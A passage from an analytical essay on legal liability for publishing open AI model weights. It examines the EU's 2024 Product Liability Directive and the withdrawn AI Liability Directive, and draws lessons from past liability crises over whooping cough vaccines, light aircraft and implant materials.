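*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces the EU's 1985 product liability law, treats software as a product. Manufacturers must pay for injuries caused by defects even if they took every reasonable care. Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims sue over carelessness, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

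### What a manufacturer has to pay for

Article 4 of the Product Liability Directive lists software among products, and the preamble adds AI systems, whether people install them or use them over the internet. This settles for the EU whether software is a product, a question on which American courts still disagree. It is less clear whether model weights on their own count as a product. The preamble excludes information, including "the mere source code of software", and a releaser might argue that a file of numbers is only information until someone runs it.

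A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the rules make this easier than in an ordinary lawsuit. Courts can order the manufacturer to hand over evidence, and they presume a defect if it refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity.

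A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge of the time. It cannot use a contract to limit what it owes the victim, so the disclaimer in an open licence would not protect a commercial releaser. National law cannot cap the amount either.

The Directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. It largely excludes property and data used for work. It does not cover purely financial loss, so the victims of the bank fraud would have no claim under it even if a large company had published the model. The business that owns the power grid in the cyberattack example would have no claim either, although a patient injured in the blackout might.

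The patient would still have to show that the model was defective. Courts consider how people can be expected to use a product, including careless use by tired adults or children, but the preamble extends this only to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances". A cyberattack would hardly qualify. However, Article 13 keeps a manufacturer fully liable when a defect and a third party's act together cause the harm, and the preamble's example is someone exploiting a security weakness. A lawyer could argue that safeguards anyone can remove are such a weakness, but this argument seems weak because the attacker used the model as a tool and did not exploit a flaw in something the patient owned.

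### A pill dispenser with a free model inside

Suppose a company builds the university's minority-language model into a pill dispenser that takes spoken instructions. The model processes a request incorrectly, the dispenser releases a double dose, and the user's lost wages and medical costs total €60,000.

The dispenser company pays because it is liable for defective components that it built into the product, even if it tested the model carefully. The user should have little trouble proving the defect, since courts presume one when a product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use.

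The university is not liable under the Directive. According to the preamble, which covers almost exactly this case, a manufacturer that integrates free software can be liable for its defects, but the software's non-commercial author is not, because it never placed a product on the market. This answers the Python Software Foundation's fear about products containing Python code. The dispenser company also cannot use the Directive to recover the money from the university, because Article 14 applies only to businesses that are themselves liable under the Directive.

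But the Directive doesn't affect other claims under national law, so the user could still sue the university for negligence. A German university might also be drawn into the case against the company. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), the Bundestag added a power for courts to order disclosure from third parties, including suppliers and software providers. These third parties can refuse to reveal trade secrets, but a research group would probably need a lawyer to respond to the order.

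If a startup fine-tunes the university's model and sells the result to the dispenser company, the startup becomes a manufacturer too. The user can then claim the whole €60,000 from either the startup or the dispenser company. The startup can avoid liability by proving that the dispenser's design, or the instructions the dispenser company gave it, caused the defect. Someone who modifies a product can also avoid liability by proving that the defect lies in a part they didn't change. That defence is harder to use for a fine-tuned model than for a refurbished washing machine, because training may have changed weights throughout the model.

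The one concession to small software firms is that a customer can agree not to recover from them any damages it has paid. The startup could ask the dispenser company for such a term, but the user could still sue the startup directly, and would have strong reason to if the dispenser company went bankrupt.

### When the releaser also sells hosting

Suppose instead that a company publishes the model for free and also charges for access to it on its own servers. If the dispenser runs on the paid service, the releaser is liable alongside the dispenser company. The releaser also stays liable for defects that arise later, such as those caused by a bad update, because it still controls the model.

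If the dispenser company downloaded the free copy, the answer depends on whether the releaser supplied it in the course of a commercial activity. Free supply can be commercial, since the Directive covers products that businesses give away, for example in a sponsorship campaign. The preamble protects software on open repositories "unless that occurs in the course of a commercial activity", which repeats the same test. It gives two clear signs of commercial supply: charging a price, and using personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Unlike the preamble of the Cyber Resilience Act, it does not mention an intention to make money through a related platform.

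A court would probably still treat a free copy of a model as commercial if the releaser published it to attract hosting customers. Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian who builds his own software, reaches a similar view in *Neue Produkthaftung* about a free tool on a company's website, though he is not quite sure. If courts do take this view, such a releaser has some reason to keep the weights private and sell only access, because free copies would add to its possible liability.

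Open licences create another problem for companies that release models commercially. A manufacturer is normally not liable for defects that arise after it has supplied the product, unless they result from a substantial modification within its control. The Directive defines control to include authorising someone else's modification, and an open licence authorises anyone to modify the model. Read literally, this could make the company liable for a defect that a third party introduced by fine-tuning. Under the preamble, a manufacturer does not consent to someone connecting another component merely by leaving it technically possible or failing to forbid it, which supports a narrower reading. But an open licence expressly permits changes. The legislators were probably thinking of approved repairers and app suppliers, and courts will have to decide whether the same words apply to model weights.

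The university could also lose its exclusion if it put a free demonstration online and kept users' personal data to train its next model. It would then be supplying the software in exchange for data, which is commercial under the preamble. It could avoid this by deleting the data.

### When the rules begin and where

The Directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text applied it to products placed on the market after 9 December and kept the old law for those supplied before that date, so neither law would have covered a product launched on 9 December itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed the gap in May. Models released before 9 December 2026 stay under the 1985 rules, under which it was disputed whether software was a product. A dispenser that first goes on sale in 2027 comes under the new rules even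 if the model inside it is older.

A directive takes effect through national laws, which member states had to pass by 9 December 2026. At least four had done so by early December. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Germany published its act on 27 October. The German act keeps the exclusion for non-commercial open-source software, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, a report on the technology site ifun.

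Other countries were behind. Januschewsky found no government bill before the Austrian parliament on 4 December, and Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports on the same date that Ireland had not published a draft. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a law that would take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Reed Smith had found no public movement in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that Northern Ireland must also adopt the Directive under its special trading arrangements. Northern Ireland had made no significant progress by September. Victims in a country that misses the deadline will generally have to rely on its older law for the time being.

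The national laws should be nearly identical, because the Directive forbids stricter or looser rules except where it allows a choice, but some differences remain. Finland will not let manufacturers argue in their defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany mostly will. This matters for AI because developers often learn what a model can do only after release. Reed Smith also notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals make it easier for victims to obtain the presumptions about proof, and that courts may have to decide whether the Directive permits this. A releaser cannot easily choose which country's rules apply, since a model on a public site is available in all of these countries.

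### The withdrawn proposal on proof

The AI Liability Directive was meant for fault-based claims, such as negligence. It would have made these claims easier to prove without imposing strict liability. Its main tools, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial Intelligence liability directive*, would have let courts compel AI providers to disclose evidence and required courts to presume causation if certain conditions were met. Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* gives the example of a job applicant who suffers discrimination by recruitment software, a harm that product liability does not cover.

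Rules of proof can greatly change a releaser's expected damages. Suppose a victim who loses €1 million has an even chance of proving that the releaser was careless and, if that succeeds, a one in five chance of proving that the carelessness caused the loss. The victim wins 10% of the time, so the releaser's expected damages after such a loss are €100,000. A presumption that raised the second chance to four in five would increase them to €400,000 without changing the releaser's duty of care. This would matter most for open weights, because victims find it hard to trace harm to a particular model. The bank fraud victims might have benefited, provided their national law let them claim for lost money.

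Axel Voss, the German conservative who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, worried in 2024 that it overlapped with the new product liability rules. He still thought those rules left enough gaps to justify continuing, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. That July, the Commission sent legislators an updated version that gave more responsibility to companies that deploy AI systems.

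On 11 February 2025 the Commission listed the proposed Directive for withdrawal. Reed Smith's *The EU legislative machine pulls back* quotes its stated reason in full: it saw "no foreseeable agreement" and would consider another proposal or approach. The Commission did not claim that the Directive would stop anyone from publishing models. The announcement came as US vice-president JD Vance criticised European AI rules at a summit in Paris, where the Commission's president promised to cut red tape. Mondaq's *EU Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive* describes the withdrawal as part of a shift towards deregulation and competitiveness. That may well be true, but a general wish for fewer rules is a much broader motive than concern about open models. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) adds that the proposal's prospects were already poor before the summit.

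IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* reports that technology companies had been asking for simpler rules. According to ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*, some in the industry hoped the directive's withdrawal would "clean up the patchwork" of AI regulation, while critics called it a strategic mistake. Reed Smith thought ordinary civil law and the revised product liability rules were enough.

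Unlike opponents of liability, Voss argued that large companies would gain from the withdrawal. In remarks that the law firm Wiggin quotes, he accused the Commission of choosing legal uncertainty and "a Wild West approach that only benefits Big Tech". He has a point where claims go ahead, because large companies can better afford to litigate under the different fault rules of 27 countries. But small developers also face fewer successful claims when proof is hard. After the announcement, a parliamentary committee voted to continue work on AI liability, and some member states also resisted the withdrawal. *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the Commission had formally withdrawn the proposal by the end of July 2025.

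### How far EU law accepted the objection

The Directive accepts the chilling-effect objection for non-commercial releasers, in almost the same terms. According to the preamble, the exclusion exists "in order not to hamper innovation or research". The same phrase appears in the recitals of the Commission's 2022 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. Legislators never showed that strict liability would have stopped these releasers from publishing, but they treated the risk as serious enough to leave victims without a strict liability claim against them.

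Legislators mostly rejected the chilling-effect objection as it applies to companies. The preamble to the Product Liability Directive calls liability without fault the "sole means" of sharing the risks of modern technology fairly, and says clearer rules will encourage people to adopt AI. But the concession to small software firms and the defence for undiscoverable defects show some concern for innovation. Much of the argument about misuse never arose, because the Directive compensates few of the losses that fraudsters and hackers cause.

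The EU's AI Act, which relies on regulators and fines, exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from writing technical documentation for regulators and from preparing information for developers who build on the models. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 training operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold. A non-profit that released a model of that size could therefore be exempt from strict liability but still have to assess and reduce the model's risks.

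It is unknown whether the Directive will lead commercial releasers to publish less, because it had not yet begun to apply in early December 2026. The Commission must report by 9 December 2030 on the Directive's costs and benefits and on whether manufacturers can get product liability insurance.

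## Vaccine and light aircraft makers that left the market

Two older American cases are relevant to whether strict liability drives suppliers away. In the 1980s, some makers of whooping cough vaccine and some makers of small propeller planes stopped supplying those products and blamed lawsuits. Congress later limited liability in both industries, so there is some evidence of how supply changed as legal costs rose and after they fell.

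### The whooping cough vaccine

In the early 1980s, American children received a combined vaccine called DTP against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). The pertussis part contained whole killed bacteria and caused more pain and fever than the version that later replaced it. Parents sued the manufacturers over seizures and brain damage that they attributed to the vaccine. The suits of 1984 claimed a total of $1.3 billion, more than 20 times that year's DTP sales, according to figures quoted in Vaxopedia's *About Those Lawsuits That Almost Put Vaccine Manufacturers out of Business* (2019). This was the amount claimed, not awarded, but with sales of less than $65 million a year, even the cost of winning the cases was a serious burden.

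The three companies selling DTP vaccine in May 1983 were Lederle, Wyeth and Connaught. According to the National Research Council's *Vaccine Supply and Innovation* (1985), an expert committee report, Wyeth announced on June 13, 1984 that it would stop selling pertussis vaccine because of its exposure to liability, the cost of litigation and the difficulty of getting adequate insurance. The same month, Connaught told the government that it would fill only existing contracts because it could not find insurance at an acceptable price.

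The vaccine remained available at first because Wyeth agreed to keep making it for Lederle to sell under Lederle's name. Then some of Lederle's own batches failed the company's quality tests. In December 1984 federal health officials warned of a shortage from January and asked doctors to postpone the doses that children usually received at 18 months and at four to six years. The government had no DTP stockpile to draw on. It had started stockpiling childhood vaccines in 1983 but spent the first year's money on polio and measles vaccines, which had only one supplier each and so seemed more likely to run short than DTP, which had three.

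Prices rose too. Representative Henry Waxman said at a congressional hearing on the shortage that DTP's price had risen 700% in one year and 2,000% in two, according to the Pink Sheet, a pharmaceutical trade newsletter. A dose that cost Lederle 20 cents to make sold for $2.80. Manning (1996) estimates that by 1985 the change in liability had reduced the number of children properly immunised with the DTP and polio vaccines by about a million. Whooping cough cases and deaths had increased in Britain and Japan when immunisation there fell much further than this, so nobody seriously disputed that withdrawing the vaccine was harmful.

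### Why Wyeth and Connaught stopped

Liability was probably the main reason the two companies stopped selling DTP in 1984, but it does not explain why there were so few suppliers to begin with. The number of vaccine manufacturers fell from 26 in 1967 to 3 in 1986, according to *How the Fall of Vaccine Manufacturers Could Impact Public Health*, a post on the pro-vaccination blog Shot of Prevention. Much of that decline must have come before the DTP suits. The National Research Council lists several other reasons vaccines were an unattractive business. A vaccine that works for life brings few repeat sales, governments bought 40 to 50% of the doses of many childhood vaccines at reduced prices, and exports were small. Measles, mumps and rubella vaccines had only one maker left, although the wave of litigation was about pertussis.

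Connaught's return to the market is the best evidence on the 1984 withdrawals. Its managers testified in December that they had continued manufacturing DTP and would distribute it if the government gave them some protection from liability. Shortly afterwards, the company found insurance and resumed sales without that protection. The law had not changed, so Connaught had stayed out because it lacked insurance at a price it would pay. The Los Angeles Times' contemporary report *Vaccines* also credits one company's return with ending the shortage. NDSU's *The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (NVICP) and Vaccine Manufacturer Liability* (2025), a university handout, says only one company was still making pertussis vaccine in the country by the end of 1985, which is hard to reconcile with Connaught's return.

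Court judgments alone would not have frightened insurers much. The National Research Council found eight reported American cases, going back to 1920, that held anyone liable for a defective human vaccine. Under the usual rule, a properly made vaccine with proper warnings was not defective, even though it would inevitably injure a few recipients. But two federal appeals decisions had made that rule less reliable.

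In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), a young girl in Texas developed polio after receiving an oral polio vaccine at a county clinic. Wyeth did not run the clinic, and it had shipped the vaccine to the state health department with a leaflet warning of the risk. Experts testified that the child had probably caught a naturally occurring strain. The court still upheld a verdict against Wyeth, reasoning that the company knew such clinics gave vaccines without individual medical advice and should have ensured that someone warned the parents. It did not explain how Wyeth could have done that at distant clinics. A developer that releases an open model could be in much the same position if a downstream app ignores its usage policy. *Givens v. Lederle* (1977) extended the duty to a vaccine given by a private paediatrician.

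The judge in *Reyes*, John Minor Wisdom, defended the result on economic grounds. He wrote that vaccine injuries were predictable, so the manufacturer should treat them as a cost of doing business and recover it through higher prices. Lederle did something like this with DTP when it stayed in the market and charged far more, although the increase may also reflect its market power, since its rivals had just left.

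The law professor Edmund Kitch, who had served on the committee behind the National Research Council's report, argued at the time that liability law had had "disastrous effects" on vaccines. That is a fair description of what happened to DTP in 1984, but it would not have happened without the conditions in the insurance market and profits too thin to make a hard-to-insure product worthwhile.

### The 1986 compensation programme

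Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act in 1986 to stabilise the market, preserve public confidence in immunisation and give injured families an easier route to payment than a lawsuit, according to KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs*. A family files a petition in the Court of Federal Claims against the health secretary, not the manufacturer, and does not have to show that anyone was careless. Sonoran News explains that the family can accept the court's judgment or reject it and sue the manufacturer, but the right to sue is narrow. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled for Wyeth in a suit by the parents of Hannah Bruesewitz, who had seizures after a DTP dose in 1992. Claims Journal's *Vaccine Makers Shielded from Lawsuits, Supreme Court Rules* (2011) describes the Act as shielding companies from most suits.

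A tax on each dose pays for the awards. In the programme's early years the tax on DTP was $4.56, as the Pink Sheet reported, which was more than the price of a dose in 1984. An overview by HRSA (2025), the federal agency that runs the programme, gives the present rate as $0.75 for each disease a vaccine prevents, or $2.25 for a vaccine against three. Awards cover medical expenses, lost wages and reasonable lawyers' fees. Payments for pain and suffering are capped at $250,000, and the death benefit is the same amount.

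New suits against DTP suppliers fell from 255 in 1986 to 50 in 1989, according to industry testimony reported by the Pink Sheet. About 80% of people with pending DTP suits chose to file under the programme instead. Connaught had cut its price by 59% since 1987, "principally due to the perceived reduced litigation liability", its government affairs director said. The company wanted Congress to keep the programme, so it had a reason to credit the Act. Still, the price rose and fell with the lawsuits, which is good evidence that liability made up a large part of it. There is less evidence that the Act brought in new manufacturers.

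By August 2026, people had filed 30,096 petitions with the programme since 1988 (HRSA, 2026). The court had decided 26,670 of them, almost exactly half in the petitioner's favor, and the programme had paid about $5.6 billion. Between 2006 and 2024, roughly one person received compensation for every million doses distributed. *Report from the Department of Justice* (Pearlman, 2025) covers June 2024 to November 2025. About 94% of new petitions in that period concerned adults, although Congress had created the programme for childhood vaccines, and about 85% of the cases decided ended in payment. Nearly half of those paid were settlements in which the health department had not conceded the claim, so a payment does not prove that a vaccine caused the injury.

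The politics of the federal vaccine injury compensation program have become less settled. In October 2026 the health department, under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced a plan to strengthen research on vaccine injuries. *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (Alvarado, 2026) describes a new clinic at the National Institutes of Health, an updated monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects. More reports could lead to more petitions for compensation, and the tax on vaccines would have to pay for any that succeed.

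### The fall in light aircraft production

General aviation means all civil flying outside the airlines, from corporate jets to hobbyists' propeller planes. American manufacturers shipped 18,000 of these aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994, according to *General Aviation* (2001), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office. Shipments of small piston-engine planes fell most. *General Aviation Engineering in a Product Liability Environment* (Peterman, 1994), an industry account that blames liability for the decline, gives figures of 10,000 to 15,000 new planes a year in the late 1970s and barely 500 a year when it was written.

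Before 1994, there was no time limit on suing a plane's manufacturer. Cessna, Beech and Piper had been building planes since around 1930, and people still flew thousands of aircraft from the 1930s and 1940s, so a company could be sued over a design that was decades old. The industry's spending on claims and legal defence rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. Cessna stopped making piston planes in the mid-1980s, and Piper was in bankruptcy proceedings by 1991, according to AIN (2024), an aviation news outlet.

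In 1987 the three companies put their liability costs at $70,000 to $100,000 for every aircraft they built. Most of the claims involved planes already in service, so liability costs depended little on how many new ones a company built. The industry's $210 million came to $84,000 per plane when spread over the roughly 2,500 aircraft that AIN gives for the mid-1980s. It would have come to less than $12,000 per plane if the industry had still been shipping 18,000. The collapse in sales therefore explains much of the cost per plane, and higher prices in turn reduced sales further. The average price of a new single-engine piston plane rose from just over $25,000 in 1975 to nearly $112,000 in 1990, more than doubling after inflation.

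### Recession, fuel and used planes

By 1985 aircraft shipments had already fallen by about 86%, in a period that included recessions in 1980 and 1981–82. But sales did not recover when the economy grew for most of the rest of the decade, so recession cannot fully explain the decline. Fuel and maintenance became more expensive, and Congress repealed a tax credit that had helped businesses buy planes. The experts GAO consulted also thought people with money to spend were turning to boats, skiing and sports cars.

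Besides liability, the stock of used planes is probably the strongest explanation for the fall in sales. Manufacturers had sold thousands of planes a year in the 1970s that could last more than 30 years, and by the experts' account new planes had few important improvements in safety or technology. A buyer could get nearly the same aircraft second-hand for much less. This would have depressed sales for years after a boom even without lawsuits, but liability added to the price of new planes, which made used ones more attractive.

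GAO's experts thought product liability had played a large role in the slump in light aircraft sales, but rated the price of a new plane as the factor with the greatest impact. There were only six experts, and one came from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association. Five years after the law limiting manufacturers' liability passed, Aviation Consumer reported that almost every group in the industry had campaigned for it. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, go further than GAO and attribute a 90% fall in sales to rising liability expenses. Given the timing, that seems too much to blame on one cause. Liability more likely deepened and prolonged the slump.

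### The 1994 Act and the recovery

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 bars most injury and death suits against manufacturers of aircraft with fewer than 20 seats once 18 years have passed since delivery. A newly installed part starts its own 18-year period. About two-thirds of the fleet was already old enough for the limit to apply when the Act passed. One large manufacturer told GAO that its open lawsuits had fallen from around 900 in the early 1980s to about 80.

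Aircraft shipments tripled, from 928 in 1994 to 2,816 in 2000, and shipments of piston aircraft grew even faster. Cessna had promised to resume production if Congress changed the law, and it reopened its single-engine lines in 1996. That is better evidence than any expert panel's opinion, because the company put money behind its claim. But Cessna had spoken of making more than 2,000 planes a year, and by 2001 it had shipped only about 3,000 in all. The industry's output in 2000 was less than a sixth of its 1978 level. Prices kept rising, by 25% after inflation between 1994 and 1999, partly because manufacturers were selling more advanced planes. The economy was also booming in the late 1990s, and fractional ownership, in which several businesses share an aircraft, increased demand for corporate planes.

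It is a little puzzling that the Act would have revived production. Cessna owed damages on its old planes whether or not it built new ones, so those claims should not have affected its decision to reopen a factory. For a plane sold in 1996, the Act removed only claims arising after 2014. At an interest rate of 8%, a dollar due in 18 years costs a company about 25 cents today, so the saving on each new plane was modest. The Act may have helped in other ways. Companies with fewer old claims had more cash and looked safer to lenders and insurers, and some may have set their prices to recover past liabilities, even though economic theory recommends against it. Or the boom may have contributed more to the revival than the Act did.

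Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that ending liability for old planes made flying safer. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, their 2008 working paper, treats the 18-year limit on liability as a natural experiment. A manufacturer made its design decisions long before a plane turned 18, and every plane of a given model has the same safety features, so any change in accidents at that age should come from owners and pilots. Helland and Tabarrok drew a sample of 20,000 aircraft from federal registration and accident records for 1982 to 2003. Half had been in an accident, and they weighted the sample to correct for this.

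Helland and Tabarrok compared older and younger planes before and after the 1994 Act, which exempted makers from most lawsuits over planes more than 18 years old. They allowed for the model, the year of manufacture and the ordinary effects of ageing. Losing the right to sue was associated with a fall of about 11% in the yearly chance of an accident, from roughly 0.74% to 0.66%. A separate test, using only planes that turned 18 in the years after the Act, gave almost the same result. When they assumed, as a check, that the law had passed in 1987, the effect disappeared, as it should if the Act caused it. A comparison of planes aged exactly 17 and 19 also showed a drop, of about 15%, but it was not statistically significant. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012), the published article, uses the same 18-year exemption, and Tabarrok gave its estimate as 13.6% in Marginal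 Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

Owners who could no longer sue seem to have become more careful. They retired planes sooner, and pilots were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. The working paper also finds a 67% drop in night flying, but there was little night flying before the Act and the paper had only two years of flying data after it. Its estimate of total hours flown is too imprecise to support a firm conclusion.

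This is strong evidence that liability can make the people it protects less careful. It does not show whether liability had made manufacturers more careful, because the study deliberately holds their decisions fixed. Nelson and Drews argue that liability also reduced safety by reducing the number of new planes. They estimate that the resulting ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35% between 1981 and 2000. If used planes and recession caused part of the slump in sales, they also caused part of the ageing, so liability would not explain the whole increase.

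### How closely open weights resemble vaccines and planes

Vaccine and light aircraft makers could raise prices to cover liability costs, but a university group that gives away a minority-language model cannot. Lederle could raise the price of a dose from cents to dollars and stay in business because parents needed the vaccine. Aircraft makers fared worse when they raised prices, since their customers could buy used planes or take up other hobbies. In this respect, the objection to liability is stronger for open weights than it was for either industry.

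Insurance is harder to compare. Connaught's withdrawal shows how much can depend on it, and some insurers now exclude generative AI from their policies. Vaccine injuries could be counted, at roughly one compensated case per million doses in recent years, so an insurer could estimate its losses if it knew which injuries courts would make it pay for. Light aircraft accidents also had a long record. Nobody has comparable figures for attacks carried out with open models, and one attack might cost more than an insurer could pay. But most releases carry so little risk that their publishers have never looked for insurance.

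How much the public loses depends partly on the number of suppliers. When two of three DTP makers withdrew, children missed doses within months. If the university group withdraws, people can download plenty of other models, though none may work as well in that language. The vaccine case is a better guide to the few companies that train large open models. Even there, the public has an important advantage, because vaccines expire and have to be made again, while people keep the weights they have already downloaded. If a company stops publishing, the public loses its future models but keeps the old ones, much as Cessna's old planes went on flying. If newer models had better safeguards, people who made do with older ones might run more risk, which would be the same kind of harm that Nelson and Drews describe.

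Both industries also show how long liability can last. A developer cannot recall weights it has released, just as Cessna could not recall a plane from 1946, and withholding its next model would not prevent claims over those already released. But an open model probably goes out of use much faster than a plane, because users move to better ones.

The vaccine and aircraft cases differ from open model release most in how the harm happens. A vaccine or a plane injures people who are using it as its maker intended. In the bank fraud example, the fraudster uses the model for a crime, and the releaser would have strong arguments that the fraudster is to blame. That makes a successful suit less likely than it was against an aircraft maker, and it weakens the objection's first premise, that the rule makes the releaser liable for what others do. *Reyes* came closest to the fraud example, because the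 court held Wyeth liable for a clinic's failure to pass on a warning, but the clinic meant no harm.

Neither case fits the third premise, that small suppliers leave first. Wyeth and Cessna were large, and the oldest aviation companies faced potential liability for the most old planes. From 1989 to 1992, owners registered more new single-engine planes built from kits than planes from the traditional manufacturers. Liability may therefore have moved production from established companies to hobbyists, whereas opponents of AI liability predict that it would entrench established companies. The shift was not obviously an improvement, because kit planes have higher accident rates. Something similar could happen with open models if companies stopped publishing them and anonymous uploaders continued.

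### What Congress kept

Congress limited liability in both industries without abolishing it. For vaccines it replaced most lawsuits with a fund, and for aircraft it kept the manufacturer's full liability for 18 years. These choices followed from the harms involved. Even a perfectly made vaccine injures a few people, and their vaccination protects everyone else by reducing the spread of disease. Leaving the injured without compensation would have been unfair and might have discouraged other parents from vaccinating their children. With aircraft, Congress removed the claims that could do least to improve safety. A lawsuit over a plane built in 1960 could not change its design, but a company designing a new plane still had to consider 18 years of possible suits.

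Both industries also needed a regulator's approval before selling their products, from the Food and Drug Administration for vaccines and the Federal Aviation Administration for planes. Limiting lawsuits left that requirement in place. No American agency has to approve a model before someone publishes its weights, so a similar limit for open models would remove a larger share of the existing pressure to take care.

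A fund for victims of misused models would be harder to finance than the vaccine fund, because there is no sale to tax when people download a model for free. Legislators could tax paid AI services or cloud computing instead, but then companies that keep their models closed would pay for harm done with models that others had released, and they would object. Proof would also be a problem. A court can check whether a child had a DTP dose shortly before a seizure, but it can rarely trace a fraud to a particular model. A fund that paid all victims of bank fraud would not need to trace the model, but it would become a general scheme for victims of crime.

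A time limit like the one for aircraft would be simpler, and it could be much shorter than 18 years, because the marginal risk of most models falls as newer ones overtake them. In the $50 million example, strict liability stopped the release because the publisher's $2 million gain was less than the $10 million in expected harm. If a tenth of that harm were expected in the first year, a one-year limit would cut the publisher's expected damages to $1 million, and it would publish. But victims would bear the other $9 million. The publisher would also have less reason to withhold a model whose dangers would take more than a year to appear, and it could do nothing to prevent those dangers after release.

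## Implant suppliers and studies of liability and innovation

Vaccine and aircraft makers sold finished products, but someone who releases a general-purpose model supplies an ingredient, and other people decide what to make with it. The closest parallel in other industries is the American market for the plastics and silicone in medical implants. Large chemical companies sold small amounts of these materials to device makers, but many stopped after patients sued the suppliers over the finished implants.

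### Why DuPont stopped supplying implant makers

In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved its product in 1983, and oral surgeons liked it. Then the implants began to break up inside patients, and the surrounding bone wasted away. Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the plastic. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo 2019), an economic study of the episode, reports that 1,605 patients and their spouses brought 651 suits in more than 40 states.

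Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and the company earned a few thousand dollars from them in total. It won every case that went to trial, but its defence took ten years and cost over $40 million, or about $61,000 per suit. Under American common law, a company that supplies sound general-purpose material is usually not liable for what a knowledgeable buyer makes with it. DuPont therefore had little chance of losing at trial, and nearly all its losses were defence costs.

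Recipients of silicone breast implants were suing at about the same time. Dow Corning, a leading manufacturer, went bankrupt in 1995, and plaintiffs also sued companies that had supplied silicone, including General Electric and Union Carbide.

For 30 years chemical companies had a policy of not refusing materials to the medical industry, although one industry study put polymer sales for implants at just 0.005% of the revenue from other uses. DuPont told buyers that it had not made the material for medical use and that they must rely on their own judgement, much as an open licence disclaims liability for a model. In January 1993 it wrote to customers that it could no longer justify these sales because of "unpredictable and excessive costs", and that it would phase out supplies for permanent implants within about a year. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning had already stopped. In an industry survey,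 about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, and said this was mainly because they feared product liability suits. Many of the others made buyers promise to cover their legal losses and prove that they had the insurance and assets to do so.

This strongly supports premise 2 of the objection, that releasers withdraw instead of taking more care. DuPont could hardly have taken more care, because it did not design implants and lacked the expertise to judge them.

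Galasso and Luo explain the withdrawal with a simple model. Suppose implant makers value a unit of plastic at anything from nothing to $1, spread evenly, and each unit sold brings the supplier an expected legal cost of *l* dollars. The supplier's most profitable price is *(1 + l)/2*. With no legal cost, it charges 50 cents and half the implant makers buy. With a legal cost of 40 cents, it charges 70 cents and 30% buy. Once the legal cost reaches $1, no price that covers it attracts buyers, so the supplier leaves this market and stays in its others. A developer that gives its model away would withdraw at a much lower legal cost.

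DuPont could also refuse one group of customers and keep selling the same plastics to everyone else. It kept supplying makers of temporary implants, under contracts that dealt with the legal risk. Someone who releases open weights cannot be this selective. If medical uses of the university's minority-language model led to lawsuits, the group could forbid those uses in the licence, but anyone could ignore the ban. To be sure of avoiding such lawsuits, it would have to withhold the model from everyone, including people who only wanted to translate a letter.

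### How far implant patenting fell

Galasso and Luo used patents to measure the effect on invention. They collected 46,645 American medical device patents with application dates from 1985 to 1995, in almost 2,700 narrow technical categories. They used a program to search the patents for words associated with implants, and counted a category as an implant category if at least 80% of its patents concerned implants. About a tenth of the categories qualified, and the rest formed the comparison group. They left out jaw and breast implants because the failures of those implants could themselves have discouraged inventors.

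Up to 1990, patenting in the implant categories and the comparison group followed similar trends. From 1990, each implant category averaged about 0.98 patents a year, 36% below the 1.54 implied by the comparison group's trend. The gap was about four times as wide in 1995 as in 1990, which fits a gradual withdrawal of suppliers. Polymer patenting did not decline, even at DuPont. The published article, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo 2022), also reports a large fall in implant patenting and no significant effect on polymers.

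The chilling effect reached implants unrelated to jaws or breasts, but there is little sign that it reached other medical devices. In the appendix to the published article, Galasso and Luo found that patenting in non-implant devices grew at about the same rate as in similar drug categories. Some companies may have moved researchers from implants to other devices, which would make the gap between the two larger than the real loss. When Galasso and Luo dropped companies that worked in both fields, most of the effect remained, and they estimated that such switching explains at most 17% of the effect.

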